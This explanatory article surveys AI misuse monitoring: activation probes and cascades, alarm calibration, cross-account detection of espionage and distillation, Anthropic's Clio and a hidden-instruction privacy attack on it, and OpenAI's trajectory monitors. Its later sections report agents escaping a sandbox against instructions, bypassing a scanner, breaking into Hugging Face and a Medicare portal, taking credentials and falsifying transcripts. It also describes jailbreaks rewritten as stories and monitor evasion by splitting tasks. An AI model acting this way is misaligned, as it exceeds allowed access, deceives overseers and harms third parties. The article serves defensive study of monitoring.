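The five probes' miss rates differed by about five percentage points on short attacks, but on long attacks mean pooling missed 99.13% and the selected probe missed 3.03%. The 20-head MultiMax probe caught every long attack, but only because it flagged most long prompts, whether or not they were attacks. It flagged only 1.12% of ordinary short requests, so an operator who tested it on short traffic would not have seen this problem.

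The long-attack figures come from a small sample. The team removed attacks that shared a core request with the training data, which left 436 of 2,147. Nearly all the published miss rates for long attacks are whole multiples of 1/231, so the test probably used 231 prompts, of which the selected probe missed seven. That sample is still easily large enough to distinguish the selected probe from probes that missed over 200.

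The team could also have solved the problem by training on long prompts. An attention probe trained this way missed only 1.34% of long attacks, but the training cost 22 times as much. Most of the cost comes from moving data. If the activation for each token held 4,000 two-byte numbers, the activations for a million-token prompt would take up 8 gigabytes, and a training set needs many such prompts. The full set did not fit in the memory of Google's AI chips, so the software had to keep swapping parts of it in and out. A developer has to repeat this training for each new model, and many times over when comparing designs.

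Kramár and colleagues used AlphaEvolve to generate and compare about 2,500 probe designs. AlphaEvolve is a Google system that has a language model repeatedly rewrite a program and keeps the best-scoring versions. The search started from an attention probe and arrived at designs that use a maximum, much like MultiMax. Its best design did about as well as the rolling design, which came out ahead 51% of the time when the team resampled its results.

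The linear probe may be better than these results suggest. On a set of public classification tasks, it did much worse than a simple linear classifier from earlier research, which the team attributes to training settings tuned for larger probes. Better settings would presumably help on short attacks, but averaging would still dilute a long one. On the same public tasks, where the test data resembled the training data, the plain attention probe did as well as any other design. The more elaborate pooling helps mainly when real prompts differ from the training prompts.

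### Two thresholds and a language model

The selected probe had a weighted error of 2.64%, compared with 2.04% for Gemini 2.5 Flash, 2.21% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 3.71% for Flash Lite, the smallest of the three models. The caption to the paper's main figure says that the probes outperform language models at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. The full results support the cost advantage, but the probe outperformed only Flash Lite. The results also support using a probe and a language model together.

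The paper's cascade has two thresholds. The system treats a prompt as harmless if the probe's score is at or below the lower threshold, and as an attack if the score is at or above the upper one. It sends only the prompts in between to the language model, whose classification is final. Anthropic's second stage instead averages the two monitors' scores.

Suppose an operator has 10,000 labelled test prompts, 500 of them attacks, and begins by sending them all to the language model. The operator can then save calls by leaving some prompts to the probe alone, starting with those it scores lowest and highest. Suppose the 9,000 lowest-scoring prompts include two attacks that only the language model would catch and 25 harmless prompts that it would wrongly flag. Leaving all 9,000 to the probe adds two misses, or 0.4% of the attacks, and removes false alarms on 0.26% of the harmless prompts. With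 a weight of 5 on the percentage of attacks missed and 50 on the percentage of harmless prompts flagged, the misses add 2 points and the avoided false alarms subtract about 13, so the operator reduces both cost and weighted error. If the probe can also classify the 200 highest-scoring prompts, the language model processes only the remaining 800, or 8%.

Kramár and colleagues set the two thresholds by working inwards from both ends of the probe's range of scores. At each step they assign to the probe whichever group of prompts adds the least weighted error per language-model call avoided. The error may fall at first, because the probe gets some prompts right that the language model gets wrong. It rises again towards the middle of the range, where the probe is less reliable. The best cascade lies between these two stages.

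In the paper's main figure, the best cascade with Flash sends about 8% of cases to the language model and makes fewer weighted errors than either monitor alone. (An appendix gives about 3% for the same cascade.) The paper also reports that a cascade can have a lower error than Flash alone at about a fiftieth of the cost, which would mean sending Flash only about 2% of prompts if they were similar in length. These comparisons are uncertain because most of the confidence intervals overlap and the team read the results for the different thresholds directly off the test data. Flash was a better second stage than the more expensive Pro at every level of spending.

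An operator with a fixed budget could get still closer to the ideal trade-off by switching randomly between two pairs of thresholds. Kramár and colleagues advise against this for misuse, because an attacker could resend a prompt until the system applied the more lenient pair.

### Attacks rewritten as stories

The selected probe missed 42.46% of the rewritten attacks, while the language model Flash missed 20.65%. The team made these attacks by asking Gemini 2.5 Pro to work harmful requests into stories. Rewriting can make a request harmless by accident, so an attack counted as successful only if Gemini's answer was at least as harmful as the answer a version without safety training gave to the original request. A cascade uses the language model only when the probe is unsure, so a story that lowers the probe's score enough never reaches the language model.

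The probe did much better on known jailbreaks, missing 2.41% of them, while Flash missed 8.74%. Most of these jailbreaks alter a harmful request mechanically, for instance by adding a string of characters at the end. The probe seems to cope better with added text than with a change of subject matter, though the paper doesn't test this explanation.

Attackers can also try more than once. In a separate experiment, the team gave a model up to ten tries to get past the monitor and told it after each one whether it had succeeded. This worked no better than starting afresh each time. An improved prompt for the attacking model then raised its success rate from 20% to 26% per try. If every request were equally vulnerable and the tries were independent, at least one of ten tries at that rate would succeed 95% of the time. The real figure would be lower, since some requests are harder to disguise.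 A probe that scores each prompt separately doesn't take earlier failed attempts into account.

The study covers only inputs, so it can't show whether a probe would detect a harmful answer partway through, as Anthropic's exchange classifier is meant to. It also covers only one kind of misuse. Kramár and colleagues acknowledge that their error bars are too wide to recommend a single design.

### From a score to an alarm

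A threshold that minimises error on test data does not guarantee any particular false positive rate in service. Gao works out how much evidence such a guarantee needs. Suppose an operator scores *m* harmless cases and sets the threshold at the highest score among them. The danger is that all *m* happened to score low, so that more than 5% of future harmless cases will exceed the threshold. The chance of this is at most 0.95ᵐ, which falls below 5% once *m* reaches 59. In general, for a permitted false positive rate *α* and a permitted chance *δ* of being wrong, the operator needs

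*m* ≥ log *δ* / log(1 − *α*).

To guarantee a false-alarm rate of 0.1% with the same confidence, the operator would need 2,995 harmless cases. Google's 812 long harmless prompts could support a limit of about 0.37% at best, and only if they were independent. For agents, repeated attempts at the same task count as one case, so a large log may contain few usable cases. Gao's test on agents working in a web application for managing customers had only 23 independent harmless cases. Even a 10% limit requires 29, so Gao's procedure set no threshold. The monitor therefore raised no alarms, which is why it had no false ones.

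Collecting enough cases to set a threshold doesn't help if the traffic then changes. In Gao's test of agents exposed to malicious instructions, 100 harmless cases were enough to set a threshold for a 10% limit on false alarms. On the test data, however, the activation probe raised false alarms in 18.7% of cases, and a combination of the probe and a text-based monitor did so in 20%. If both sets of cases had come from the same source, the probe would have had a false-alarm rate this high less than 0.2% of the time. The false-alarm rate of Google's 20-head MultiMax probe also rose when the traffic changed, from 1.12% on short prompts to 82.14% on long ones.

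Gao did find that activations can help a monitor. In a test of detecting messages in which a lot is at stake for the user, a text classifier caught 38% of them at a 5% limit, and adding activations raised this to 64%. Even so, none of the four tests met all of Gao's conditions for a usable alarm. Gao worked with small open models, so these rates may not carry over to Gemini, but the sample-size formula does not depend on the model.

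A sensible operator would therefore calibrate separately for short and long prompts and recalibrate as traffic changes. This requires a steady supply of cases that someone has confirmed are harmless.

### Probes for false answers

Researchers have also used probes to detect hallucinations, meaning false statements that a model presents as fact. *Detection Without Correction* (Roy, Misra and colleagues, 2026) tested linear probes on seven small open models, with 117 million to 7 billion parameters, using 500 trivia questions. It compared the probes with a much simpler signal, the average probability the model gave to the words it wrote.

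In all five models with at least 410 million parameters, the simpler signal separated wrong answers from right ones better than the probe did. The gap was largest in Pythia-6.9B, where the probe ranked a wrong answer as more suspicious than a right one 66% of the time, compared with 76% for the simpler signal. A company that wants to mark doubtful answers after the model has written them would do better to start with the probabilities, which the model already computes as it writes.

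A probe can, however, give a warning before the model has written anything, when a service could still look up the answer or send the question to a stronger model. This early warning is weak. In Qwen2.5-7B, the probe's ranking before the first word was right 63% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. In two of the seven models, the early signal was stronger than the signal four words into the answer, with p-values of 0.012 and 0.038. Neither result is statistically significant after a standard correction for testing seven models, which requires the smallest p-value to be below about 0.007.

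Roy and colleagues also tried to correct the errors. A linear probe identifies a direction in the space of activations along which wrong answers differ from right ones, so pushing a wrong answer's activations back along that direction might correct it. They tried six strengths of push, in both directions, on each model. None of the 42 combinations corrected any wrong answers. They applied the push at only one layer and one position, so a broader intervention might still work. But the result suggests that a probe that can detect a fault may not be able to repair it. For now, an operator whose probe flags an answer has to stop the answer, check it or send the question elsewhere.

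### Probes in newer Gemini models

Kramár and colleagues report that their findings informed the deployment of misuse probes in public versions of Gemini, but they give no results from live service. Google announced Gemini 4 Argon in September 2026, and its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) has a section on safeguards that operate while the model is running. Mowshowitz summarises that section in *Gemini 4 Argon* and lists "introspection probes" among the safeguards. These are very probably activation probes, because the January paper credits a Google team called Introspection with adding probes to Gemini. The other safeguards include language models prompted or trained to act as classifiers, fixed text patterns, and monitors that read the model's written reasoning. Mowshowitz complains that Google keeps the details vague to protect trade secrets.

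Google described the safeguards to a wider audience on 13 October, in a post by Dragan and Popa (2026), *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*. According to Punto Informatico's *Gemini 4 Argon*, an Italian press report on the announcement, Argon has three layers of real-time protection against jailbreaks. The first analyses the request and the conversation around it. The second uses internal components to detect dangerous inputs that look harmless. The third follows the model's reasoning and ends a conversation that becomes a problem. The second layer sounds like the probes. If so, Google is relying on them to catch disguised requests, the kind on which they performed worst in the January paper. Argon's probes may well be better than those for Gemini 2.5 Flash, but these accounts don't show whether they are.

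Like Anthropic with Mythos, Google gives some security professionals a way to avoid the false alarms. Help Net Security's *Google says Gemini 4 Argon can find and patch critical software flaws* (2026) reports that trusted defenders can get a version of Argon without the cybersecurity guardrails through Google's Fairwind Program.

Every new model also needs new probes. A probe is trained on one model's activations, and further training of the model changes those activations, sometimes enough to shift the probe's scores without producing an error message. A company that restores an earlier model also has to restore that model's probes and thresholds, or the monitor will be scoring activations unlike those it was trained on.

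## Finding misuse spread over many requests and accounts

Anthropic's classifiers and Google's probes score one prompt or conversation at a time. An attacker can get around them by splitting a harmful task into requests that each look ordinary, or by spreading the requests over thousands of accounts. To detect this, an operator has to compare requests, which means storing them for a while and working out which ones come from the same people.

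### An attack in small pieces

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic noticed suspicious activity in Claude Code, its programming tool. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the activity to a Chinese state-sponsored group it calls GTG-1002. The group tried to break into about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and got into a handful.

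The attackers told Claude that they worked for legitimate security firms and were testing defences. Their software split each attack into small technical jobs, such as scanning a network or trying a password, and gave these to separate instances of Claude. The software kept track of the whole attack, so Claude did each job without seeing its purpose. Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80% to 90% of the work. People chose the targets and approved the main steps, which took them a few minutes at a time.

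According to Anthropic, the "sustained nature of the attack" eventually triggered detection. The company does not say what it measured or what threshold it used, but it describes two patterns visible only across many requests. At the peak of the attack, the group sent thousands of requests, often several a second, a rate no human hacker could match. Claude also took in far more data than it wrote, because it was sorting stolen files rather than explaining things to someone. Anthropic offers both patterns as evidence that Claude was working largely on its own, but an operator could also use them to trigger alerts.

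During a ten-day investigation, Anthropic banned accounts as it found them, notified affected organisations and worked with the authorities. By then, the group had used Claude to collect passwords, create back doors and copy private data from the networks it had entered. Anthropic also found signs that the group had passed its access on to other teams. Banning the accounts did not remove the back doors, so the victims still had to find and close them themselves.

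Anthropic gives no start date for the campaign, so the detection lag is unknown. In one example, Claude took two to six hours to log in to a database with stolen credentials, copy it and sort the contents. At that speed, even a lag of one day leaves time for several thefts.

Outside security researchers criticised the report for omitting indicators of compromise, which are the internet addresses, domain names and file fingerprints that would let other organisations check their own records for the same intruder. The report also gives no evidence for blaming the Chinese state and no count of the accounts involved, so readers have to trust Anthropic on most of it. The day after publication, Anthropic corrected the claim of "thousands of requests per second" in its public summary.

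The omission of file fingerprints matters less than it might seem, because the group mostly used freely available testing tools that many legitimate firms also use. Internet addresses would still have helped. Anthropic has since partly changed its practice, and its *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) lists domains and addresses for some cases.

### Why each request passes

Suppose that one account in 100,000 belongs to an attacker, and that a request to scan a server is twice as likely to come up in an attacker's session as in an ordinary one. After one such request, the chance that the account belongs to an attacker is still only about 1 in 50,000, and no sensible monitor would raise an alert. But if the same account sends 20 requests, each twice as likely from an attacker, the evidence accumulates:

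odds after *n* requests = odds before × *r*ⁿ,

where *r* is how many times likelier each request is from an attacker. Here the odds are 2²⁰/99,999, or about 10 to 1. A monitor that scores each request separately never does this multiplication.

The formula assumes that the requests are independent pieces of evidence, and in hacking they are not. Companies pay penetration testers to break into their networks, and these testers scan servers, try passwords and write attack code in much the same order as criminal hackers do. After a few such requests, an operator can be fairly sure that someone is attacking a network, but more of them reveal little about whether the network's owner agreed to it. To judge that, the operator needs other evidence, such as who holds the account and whose network is under attack.

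Some frauds don't show up in any single conversation. Anthropic's September 2026 report describes a China-based studio that used Claude to play more than 4,700 invented people on a network of over 20 dating apps, which advertised their members as human. In two weeks, these characters talked to at least 25,000 people. The studio's instructions to Claude looked like those of an ordinary companion app, and Claude stayed in character in nearly every exchange Anthropic sampled. The studio also used other companies' models to suggest replies for its human workers and to make profile pictures, so no single AI provider had the whole record.

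### Copying a model through thousands of accounts

Training a model on a rival model's answers (distillation) raises the same problem on a larger scale. Each request is harmless on its own, and AI companies routinely distil their own models to make cheaper ones. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of copying Claude's abilities without permission. It counted more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

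This averages about 670 exchanges per account, which a busy programmer could reach in a few weeks. A limit on each account's volume would therefore miss many of these accounts.

Anthropic's counts have grown since then.

| Company | Period | Exchanges that Anthropic attributes to it |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Before the February 2026 report | Over 150,000 |
| Moonshot | Before the February 2026 report | Over 3.4 million |
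| MiniMax | Before the February 2026 report | Over 13 million |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April 2026 | Over 400,000 |
| Alibaba | May to July 2026 | Over 151 million |
| Moonshot | May to July 2026 | Over 23 million |
| Zhipu | 17 days in June and July 2026 | Over 3.4 million |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July 2026 | Over 12.1 million |

Better detection may account for part of the growth. The methods also changed. Anthropic alleges that Moonshot and DeepSeek secretly forwarded their own customers' requests to Claude, passed off Claude's answers as their own models', and saved the exchanges for training. These requests came from real people doing varied work, so they are harder to recognise than questions a laboratory wrote to collect training data.

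All these counts come from Anthropic, which has a commercial interest in stopping its competitors and uses the campaigns to argue for limits on chip exports to China. It first accused Alibaba in a June letter to two US senators, alleging 28.8 million exchanges through almost 25,000 accounts between 22 April and 5 June, Euronext reported. Alibaba did not immediately respond to requests for comment then or in September, when Internazionale's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026) covered the larger figure. Fortune (2026) asked where illicit copying ends and standard industry practice begins. That line is harder to draw for the training method than for the use of fake accounts and stolen payment cards.

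### Linking the accounts

To find a campaign like these, an operator can link any two accounts that share something unusual. Accounts linked directly or through others form a cluster.

Payment and network details are the obvious place to start. Anthropic found that DeepSeek's accounts shared payment methods. A shared internet address is weaker evidence, because everyone in an office or university may use the same one. The operator can estimate how many innocent accounts will match a suspicious one by chance:

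expected chance matches = *N* × *p*₁ × *p*₂ × …,

where *N* is the number of accounts and each *p* is the share of accounts with a given feature. Among a million accounts, a network that one in 1,000 of them uses would give 1,000 matches. If the operator also requires a set of instructions that appears in one account in 10,000, the expected number falls to 0.1. But this again assumes independence. Two hundred students who use a campus network and paste in their lecturer's instructions would match on both counts, so the operator needs more evidence before closing any accounts.

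Timing can provide some of the evidence that accounts are working together. DeepSeek's accounts sent synchronised traffic, which suggested to Anthropic that one piece of software was distributing work among them. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. Independent customers also try new models, but so many rarely switch at the same time.

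Repeated prompts are another sign of misuse. Anthropic gives the example of a prompt asking Claude to act as an expert data analyst and show complete reasoning. One such request is unremarkable, but Anthropic became suspicious when variations arrived tens of thousands of times through hundreds of coordinated accounts, all aimed at the same narrow ability. A search for identical text would miss the variations, so the operator has to compare meaning as well as wording. High volume is further evidence when most of the requests target skills that are valuable for training a model, such as coding and tool use.

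Linking accounts also catches requests that a content classifier is designed to allow. In one case from the September report, someone used Claude to draft a grant application for research on orthopoxviruses, the family that includes smallpox. The classifiers let it through because the research aimed to weaken the virus. The account looked much more suspicious because its owner had registered it with a random email address shortly before use and logged in through proxies, or relay servers, that a banned group of accounts had also used. The owner turned out to be a reseller with more than a dozen unrelated customers.

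Resellers make clusters hard to interpret. One network managed over 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed distillation traffic with other customers' requests. Some of the accounts Alibaba used also carried traffic from DeepSeek and Xiaomi. A cluster may therefore identify the reseller but not the customer, and a shared relay can link otherwise unrelated groups. Anthropic attributed campaigns to particular companies partly through request metadata, the technical details that accompany each request. Moonshot's metadata matched the public profiles of senior staff, and the timing of MiniMax's traffic matched its published product plans.

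Misuse of stolen accounts is even harder to detect, because the payment details and history belong to a legitimate customer. In the September report, an extortion gang used a victim's stolen access key for about three weeks. The operator's best chance of catching this is to notice a change in how the account is used.

Banning accounts achieves little if the organisation using them has more. When Anthropic banned a group of nearly 5,000 accounts that Alibaba was using, the traffic quickly moved to a second group. Anthropic now tries to identify the organisation behind a network before acting, so it can remove all the accounts together, and it may require suspicious users to verify their identity. Alibaba's campaign ran months after Anthropic had announced tools for detecting coordinated accounts, so those tools evidently didn't keep such networks out. A ban also can't recover the answers that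 a competitor has already saved.

### Grouping conversations before anyone reads them

Comparing prompts by meaning across millions of conversations is too much work for people, and most users would not want strangers reading theirs. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes Anthropic's system for automating this work, which the company has since renamed Anthropic Insights.

Claude first reads each conversation and answers a question about it, such as what the user wants done, leaving out private details. Software then turns each answer into an embedding, a list of numbers arranged so that similar meanings get similar lists. A method called k-means sorts the lists into groups. It places a chosen number of central points, assigns each list to the nearest, moves each point to the average of its group, and repeats until the groups settle. The aim is to make this sum as small as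 possible:

Σᵢ ‖*x*ᵢ − *c*ᵢ‖²,

where *x*ᵢ is the list for conversation *i* and *c*ᵢ is the centre of its group. Claude then writes a title and summary for each group. Clio discards groups with too few users or conversations, and another check by Claude removes summaries that contain private information. A run on 100,000 conversations cost about $49. On 19,476 invented conversations whose topics the team knew, Clio recovered the categories with 94% accuracy, compared with 5% for random guessing.

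When Anthropic studies how people use Claude, it sets a minimum size for groups of conversations and runs a final privacy check. It drops both when it looks for misuse, and a small number of authorised staff can trace results to individual accounts. If a group looks suspicious, designated reviewers may read the conversations in it. Tamkin and colleagues report that the company takes no automatic action based on a group alone.

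Clio found requests for search-engine keywords on the same topic from many accounts. None of the conversations broke the rules, but Anthropic investigated the accounts, concluded that they belonged to a spam operation and removed them. Clio also found the same elaborate prompt used for explicit role-play across many accounts, and customers reselling access to Claude.

Anthropic can also use the groups to find errors in its classifiers. In one group of unrestricted role-play on sensitive themes, the classifiers flagged only 31% of conversations. The classifiers also often flagged harmless combat statistics for Dungeons & Dragons creatures.

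The method misses rare events. If a campaign consists of 1,000 conversations among 100 million, a run that samples 250,000 would include two or three of them on average, too few to form a recognisable group. Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that Clio is not useful for finding a single case of extreme misuse and cannot establish what a user intends.

Summaries also distort what they describe. Anthropic's *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026) warns that group labels tend to exaggerate harm. Ordinary legal guidance, for example, may be labelled "uncredentialed legal advice". In the original tests, about 3% of conversations did not clearly fit their group's description. About 10% of Claude.ai conversations cover several topics, but Clio puts each conversation in only one group. When Anthropic (2026) let outside researchers use the system, it found such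 errors hard to catch because nobody could read the conversations behind a label. A label therefore gives an investigator reason to look further but does not establish misuse.

### What a summary can reveal

Clio's privacy protections have weaknesses too. In *CLIOPATRA*, Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) attacked a local copy of the system using invented medical conversations. If Clio publishes only groups of at least 50 conversations, an attacker who knows a target's age, gender and one symptom can write 49 conversations containing those details, with hidden instructions telling Claude to include the target's illness in the summary. If the target's conversation falls into the same group, the group reaches 50 and Clio publishes the summary. The attack extracted the target's medical history in up to 65% of cases, and its answers were almost always right.

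Anthropic considers such an attack possible but impractical against the real system. The company reveals a study's dates only afterwards, samples at random from a very large volume of traffic, and has staff review the results before release. Privacy specialists at Imperial College London tried for two weeks to identify users from the published summaries and failed. Annamalai and colleagues reply that the audit didn't test planted conversations, and that outside researchers or their acquaintances may know a study's design in advance.

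Random sampling is Anthropic's best defence here. A study that samples 1% of conversations will miss the target's conversation 99 times in 100, no matter how many conversations the attacker plants. This protects one chosen person fairly well, but it works less well against an attacker willing to try thousands of targets, and the distillation campaigns suggest that planting millions of conversations is feasible.

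Outsiders never see the results of Anthropic's searches for misuse, so they can't use hidden instructions to extract secrets from those results. But an abuser could presumably use hidden instructions to tell the summariser to describe a fraud as help with homework.

### How long to keep the conversations

Linking requests over weeks requires keeping a record of every user's requests. Anthropic's rules allow it to keep these records for the following periods, with exceptions for legal requirements and for dealing with violations.

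| Data | How long Anthropic may keep it |
|---|---|
| Consumer chats, if the user refuses their use in training | Up to 30 days |
| Consumer chats, if the user allows it | Five years |
| Chats that the safety systems flag as violations | Up to 2 years |
| Safety scores for those chats | Up to 7 years |
| Organisations' use of Fable and Mythos models | 30 days |

The last rule took effect on 9 June 2026. Anthropic applied it to organisations that had arranged for the company to keep none of their data, including some that use Claude through other firms' cloud services. The old terms still applied when these organisations used other models.

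Keeping flagged chats longer is a problem because many flags are wrong. If a monitor with a 1% false positive rate checked a million harmless conversations, and every flag triggered the two-year period, 10,000 of those conversations would be kept for two years. Tamkin and colleagues found that Anthropic's classifiers often flagged requests for help with CVs, perhaps because CVs contain much personal information. A false alarm could therefore keep someone's name, address and employment history in storage for longer. ConductAtlas' *Model Training Opt-Out with Safety Review Override*, an entry on a site that tracks company policies, also objects that Anthropic may train on flagged conversations even if the user has opted out.

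Anthropic's records can also include people who never chose to use Claude. DeepSeek and Moonshot forwarded their customers' requests to Anthropic, including names, company documents and working passwords. Anthropic's investigators evidently examined some of this material in detail, since the September report describes the work of individual users, including an engineer at a Chinese state-owned company.

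Anthropic replies that it cannot protect its most capable models without retaining some data. Its September report describes state-linked researchers who deliberately used arrangements under which the company kept no data, and argues that in biology a classifier cannot determine intent from the text alone. The orthopoxvirus application supports this argument, because the evidence against the account was in its login and registration details. But the case also suggests that an operator can learn a lot without keeping everyone's conversations for long.

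Keeping conversations for thirty days would cover the ten-day investigation of GTG-1002 if the relevant activity was recent when the investigation began. It would not cover all of Alibaba's three-month campaign unless Anthropic flagged the earlier conversations in time. An operator could preserve much of the evidence of coordination by keeping payment links, timing and short summaries for longer than the conversations. But a list of who asked about which illness or legal problem, and when, is sensitive even without the full text.

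## Following an agent through a long task: OpenAI's trajectory monitors

People run distillation and fraud campaigns, but an agent can also do something nobody asked for, through a series of steps that each look reasonable. To catch this, a monitor has to follow the agent's whole trajectory, from its instructions to its latest action. OpenAI built such a monitor in 2026, after one of its research models broke out of the environment it was working in.

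### A result posted to GitHub

In July 2026, OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* described a model designed to work alone for very long periods. The model had disproved a conjecture by the mathematician Paul Erdős, and OpenAI was allowing limited internal use. One of its tasks was the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible.

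The model found a better schedule for lowering the learning rate, which sets how much each training step changes a model. OpenAI had told it to post its results only to Slack, a workplace messaging service, but it followed the contest's instructions, which ask entrants to submit on GitHub, a public code-sharing site. Its sandbox (the isolated environment in which it ran) was supposed to block outside access. After an hour, the model found a flaw in the sandbox and posted the results on GitHub. Earlier models had given up when the sandbox blocked them.

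OpenAI soon closed the post, but several contestants had already read it, and six later record-setting entries cite it. One of the six came from Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, which another company was testing on the contest. Publishing a faster training method does little harm, but if the post had contained a customer's password, closing it would not have undone the leak.

The usual controls for agents examine one action at a time, blocking forbidden actions and asking the user to approve sensitive ones. In another task, the same model tried to obtain other systems' private solutions, and when an automatic scanner blocked its first attempt, it found a way past the scanner. Each step could look acceptable on its own, although no user would have approved the whole sequence. The model openly described what it was doing in its comments and written reasoning, so a monitor that read them would have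 had a good chance of catching it.

OpenAI paused access to the model and turned the failures into new tests. It had found that the model got worse at remembering instructions as a task went on, so it trained the model to follow them for longer. It also added a monitor that checks the trajectory as it grows for signs that the model is bypassing a safety boundary or a limit set by the user. The monitor can pause the session and alert the user, who then decides whether the model may continue.

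To test the new safeguards, OpenAI replayed a small set of tasks on which the model had misbehaved. The safeguards caught "considerably more" of the misconduct, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be low-severity. It did not publish the number of cases or the share caught. If the replay had included 20 serious cases and the monitor had caught them all, its true miss rate on such cases could still have been as high as 14%, at 95% confidence. The model also did not always repeat its misconduct in the replay, because it acts partly at random and OpenAI could not rebuild every environment perfectly.

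The severity ratings seem to depend partly on luck. In one missed case, the model issued a command that would have ended every process it had permission to end on that machine, but the command timed out. In another, it logged in to its user's other machines, then tried and failed to access other employees' machines, which it had no good reason to do. Neither case caused much damage, but the monitor would presumably have missed the failed attempts even if they had succeeded.

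OpenAI then restored limited access. Several weeks later, it had seen no serious circumvention of the safeguards. It had set the first version to interrupt readily and was still reducing unnecessary interruptions, but it gave no false positive rate.

### Warnings before the Hugging Face attack

OpenAI published that account on 20 July. The same day, its security staff found evidence that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. According to OpenAI's technical report on the attack, the agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit software flaws. OpenAI ran the test without its usual cybersecurity safeguards to measure the models' full ability. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any model, and agents that got stuck on these looked for ways to cheat. The unsolved tasks made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks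 that agents discussed on a message board they had improvised inside OpenAI's network.

Two staff members of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, investigated the agents' behaviour with a colleague from Redwood Research, an AI safety group. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) counts roughly 1,200 agents on the message board and about 700 in the attack. The agents ran commands on Hugging Face's servers, took credentials and copied private code.

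OpenAI's systems had recorded most of this. By the afternoon of 11 July, about 60% of the traffic on the board concerned the attack. METR worked from more than 70,000 messages and files and about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and reasoning. This was so much material that METR had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, which it describes as often unreliable.

METR found that agents had falsified small parts of about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated. OpenAI reports that none of the tampering it observed changed the logs that its graders and monitors use, so the two findings may concern different records. Still, if an agent can alter its own transcript, the operator also needs a record of the agent's actions that is created outside the agent's environment.

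No monitor examined the agents' reasoning while they worked. OpenAI had focused this kind of monitoring on its staff's use of coding agents and had done less of it on research workloads such as ExploitGym. The alerts came from security tools that monitor networks and servers.

| Date in 2026 | Warning | Response |
|---|---|---|
| 27 June | Alert for scanning inside the research network | Staff traced it to ExploitGym and the message board, and let the test continue |
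| 5 July | Alert after the agents' traffic brought down an internal server | Staff found that agents had administrator access, took the server offline and revoked their credentials; cybersecurity tests resumed on 7 July |
| 16 July | Hugging Face's announcement of a break-in | OpenAI asked the next day, as a customer, whether the break-in affected its data |
| 19 July | Alert for unusual activity by internal accounts | Staff began stopping the test about five and a half hours later |

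An internal team had also noticed the message board and forbidden internet access around 26 May. In early July, the leaders responsible for incident response still did not realize that the board existed or understand why it mattered. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes that the company missed some warnings and failed to act on others. The June alert is the clearest example of a failure to act, because it led staff to the right test and even to the message board. Scanning a network is normal in a hacking test, which may be why the on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop it.

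The alert on 19 July concerned an attack on OpenAI's own servers, and at first nobody connected it with Hugging Face. The next day, OpenAI staff found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored with an outside service, and asked Hugging Face to replace them. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them after its own break-in, and its investigators had found the name of OpenAI's internal server and the same outside storage account. Willison's favourite detail in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (2026) is that OpenAI learned it was responsible by asking the victim to revoke credentials.

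The agents first reached the public internet early on 8 July and first extracted data from Hugging Face's servers on 11 July. Detection therefore took about eleven days for the escape and eight for the break-in, and connecting the two companies' investigations took another day. iTnews' *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company* cites unnamed sources who say that OpenAI noticed only well after the threat was contained. Detection could easily have taken longer, because the alert that started OpenAI's response came from a separate attack. But a search of the transcripts for Hugging Face's name on 16 July would probably have revealed the connection four days earlier.

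The delay after the alert on 19 July gave agents time to read 956 secrets, such as passwords and keys, from OpenAI's cloud storage. They did so less than three hours after the alert, while the test was still running.

### The Medicare portal

OpenAI took much longer to discover an earlier intrusion in Australia. On 18 June, an agent was researching public medical spending during an internal evaluation when a statistics portal for Medicare, the national health insurance programme, blocked its access to some information. According to TechRadar's *This situation is obviously unacceptable*, the agent got around the restriction, opened non-public files and wrote files to an internal server. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) quotes OpenAI as saying it had found no evidence that the agent accessed patient records.

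OpenAI discovered the access on 11 August, after 54 days. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026), a blog post that compiles official statements and press reports, adds that the company was reviewing old training and evaluation activity because of the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI therefore had the records it needed to find the intrusion, but reviewed them only after another incident.

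OpenAI then took another 30 days to tell the Australian government, which it did by emailing a public inbox on 10 September. The company says it wanted to finish its investigation first, but concedes that it should have shared preliminary findings sooner. The owner of a server needs to hear about a break-in quickly, because only the owner can check everything on it and fix the vulnerability.

The government had not noticed the intrusion either, and Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said an investigation would examine why its systems had missed it. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that emails and texts show delays in Canberra too. Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal, read the email on 11 September and told the country's cybersecurity agency four days later.

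### Four layers of review

In August, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Reinforcement learning is training in which a model tries tasks and receives rewards for good results. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, the company said one purpose of the pause was to widen monitoring.

By late October, the monitoring covered every reinforcement learning run and evaluation of OpenAI's most advanced models, as well as internal use of its coding agent, Codex, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. OpenAI runs a similar system on customers' use of GPT-6 Astra whenever the model has tools. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for Astra describes the computing power this requires as significant.

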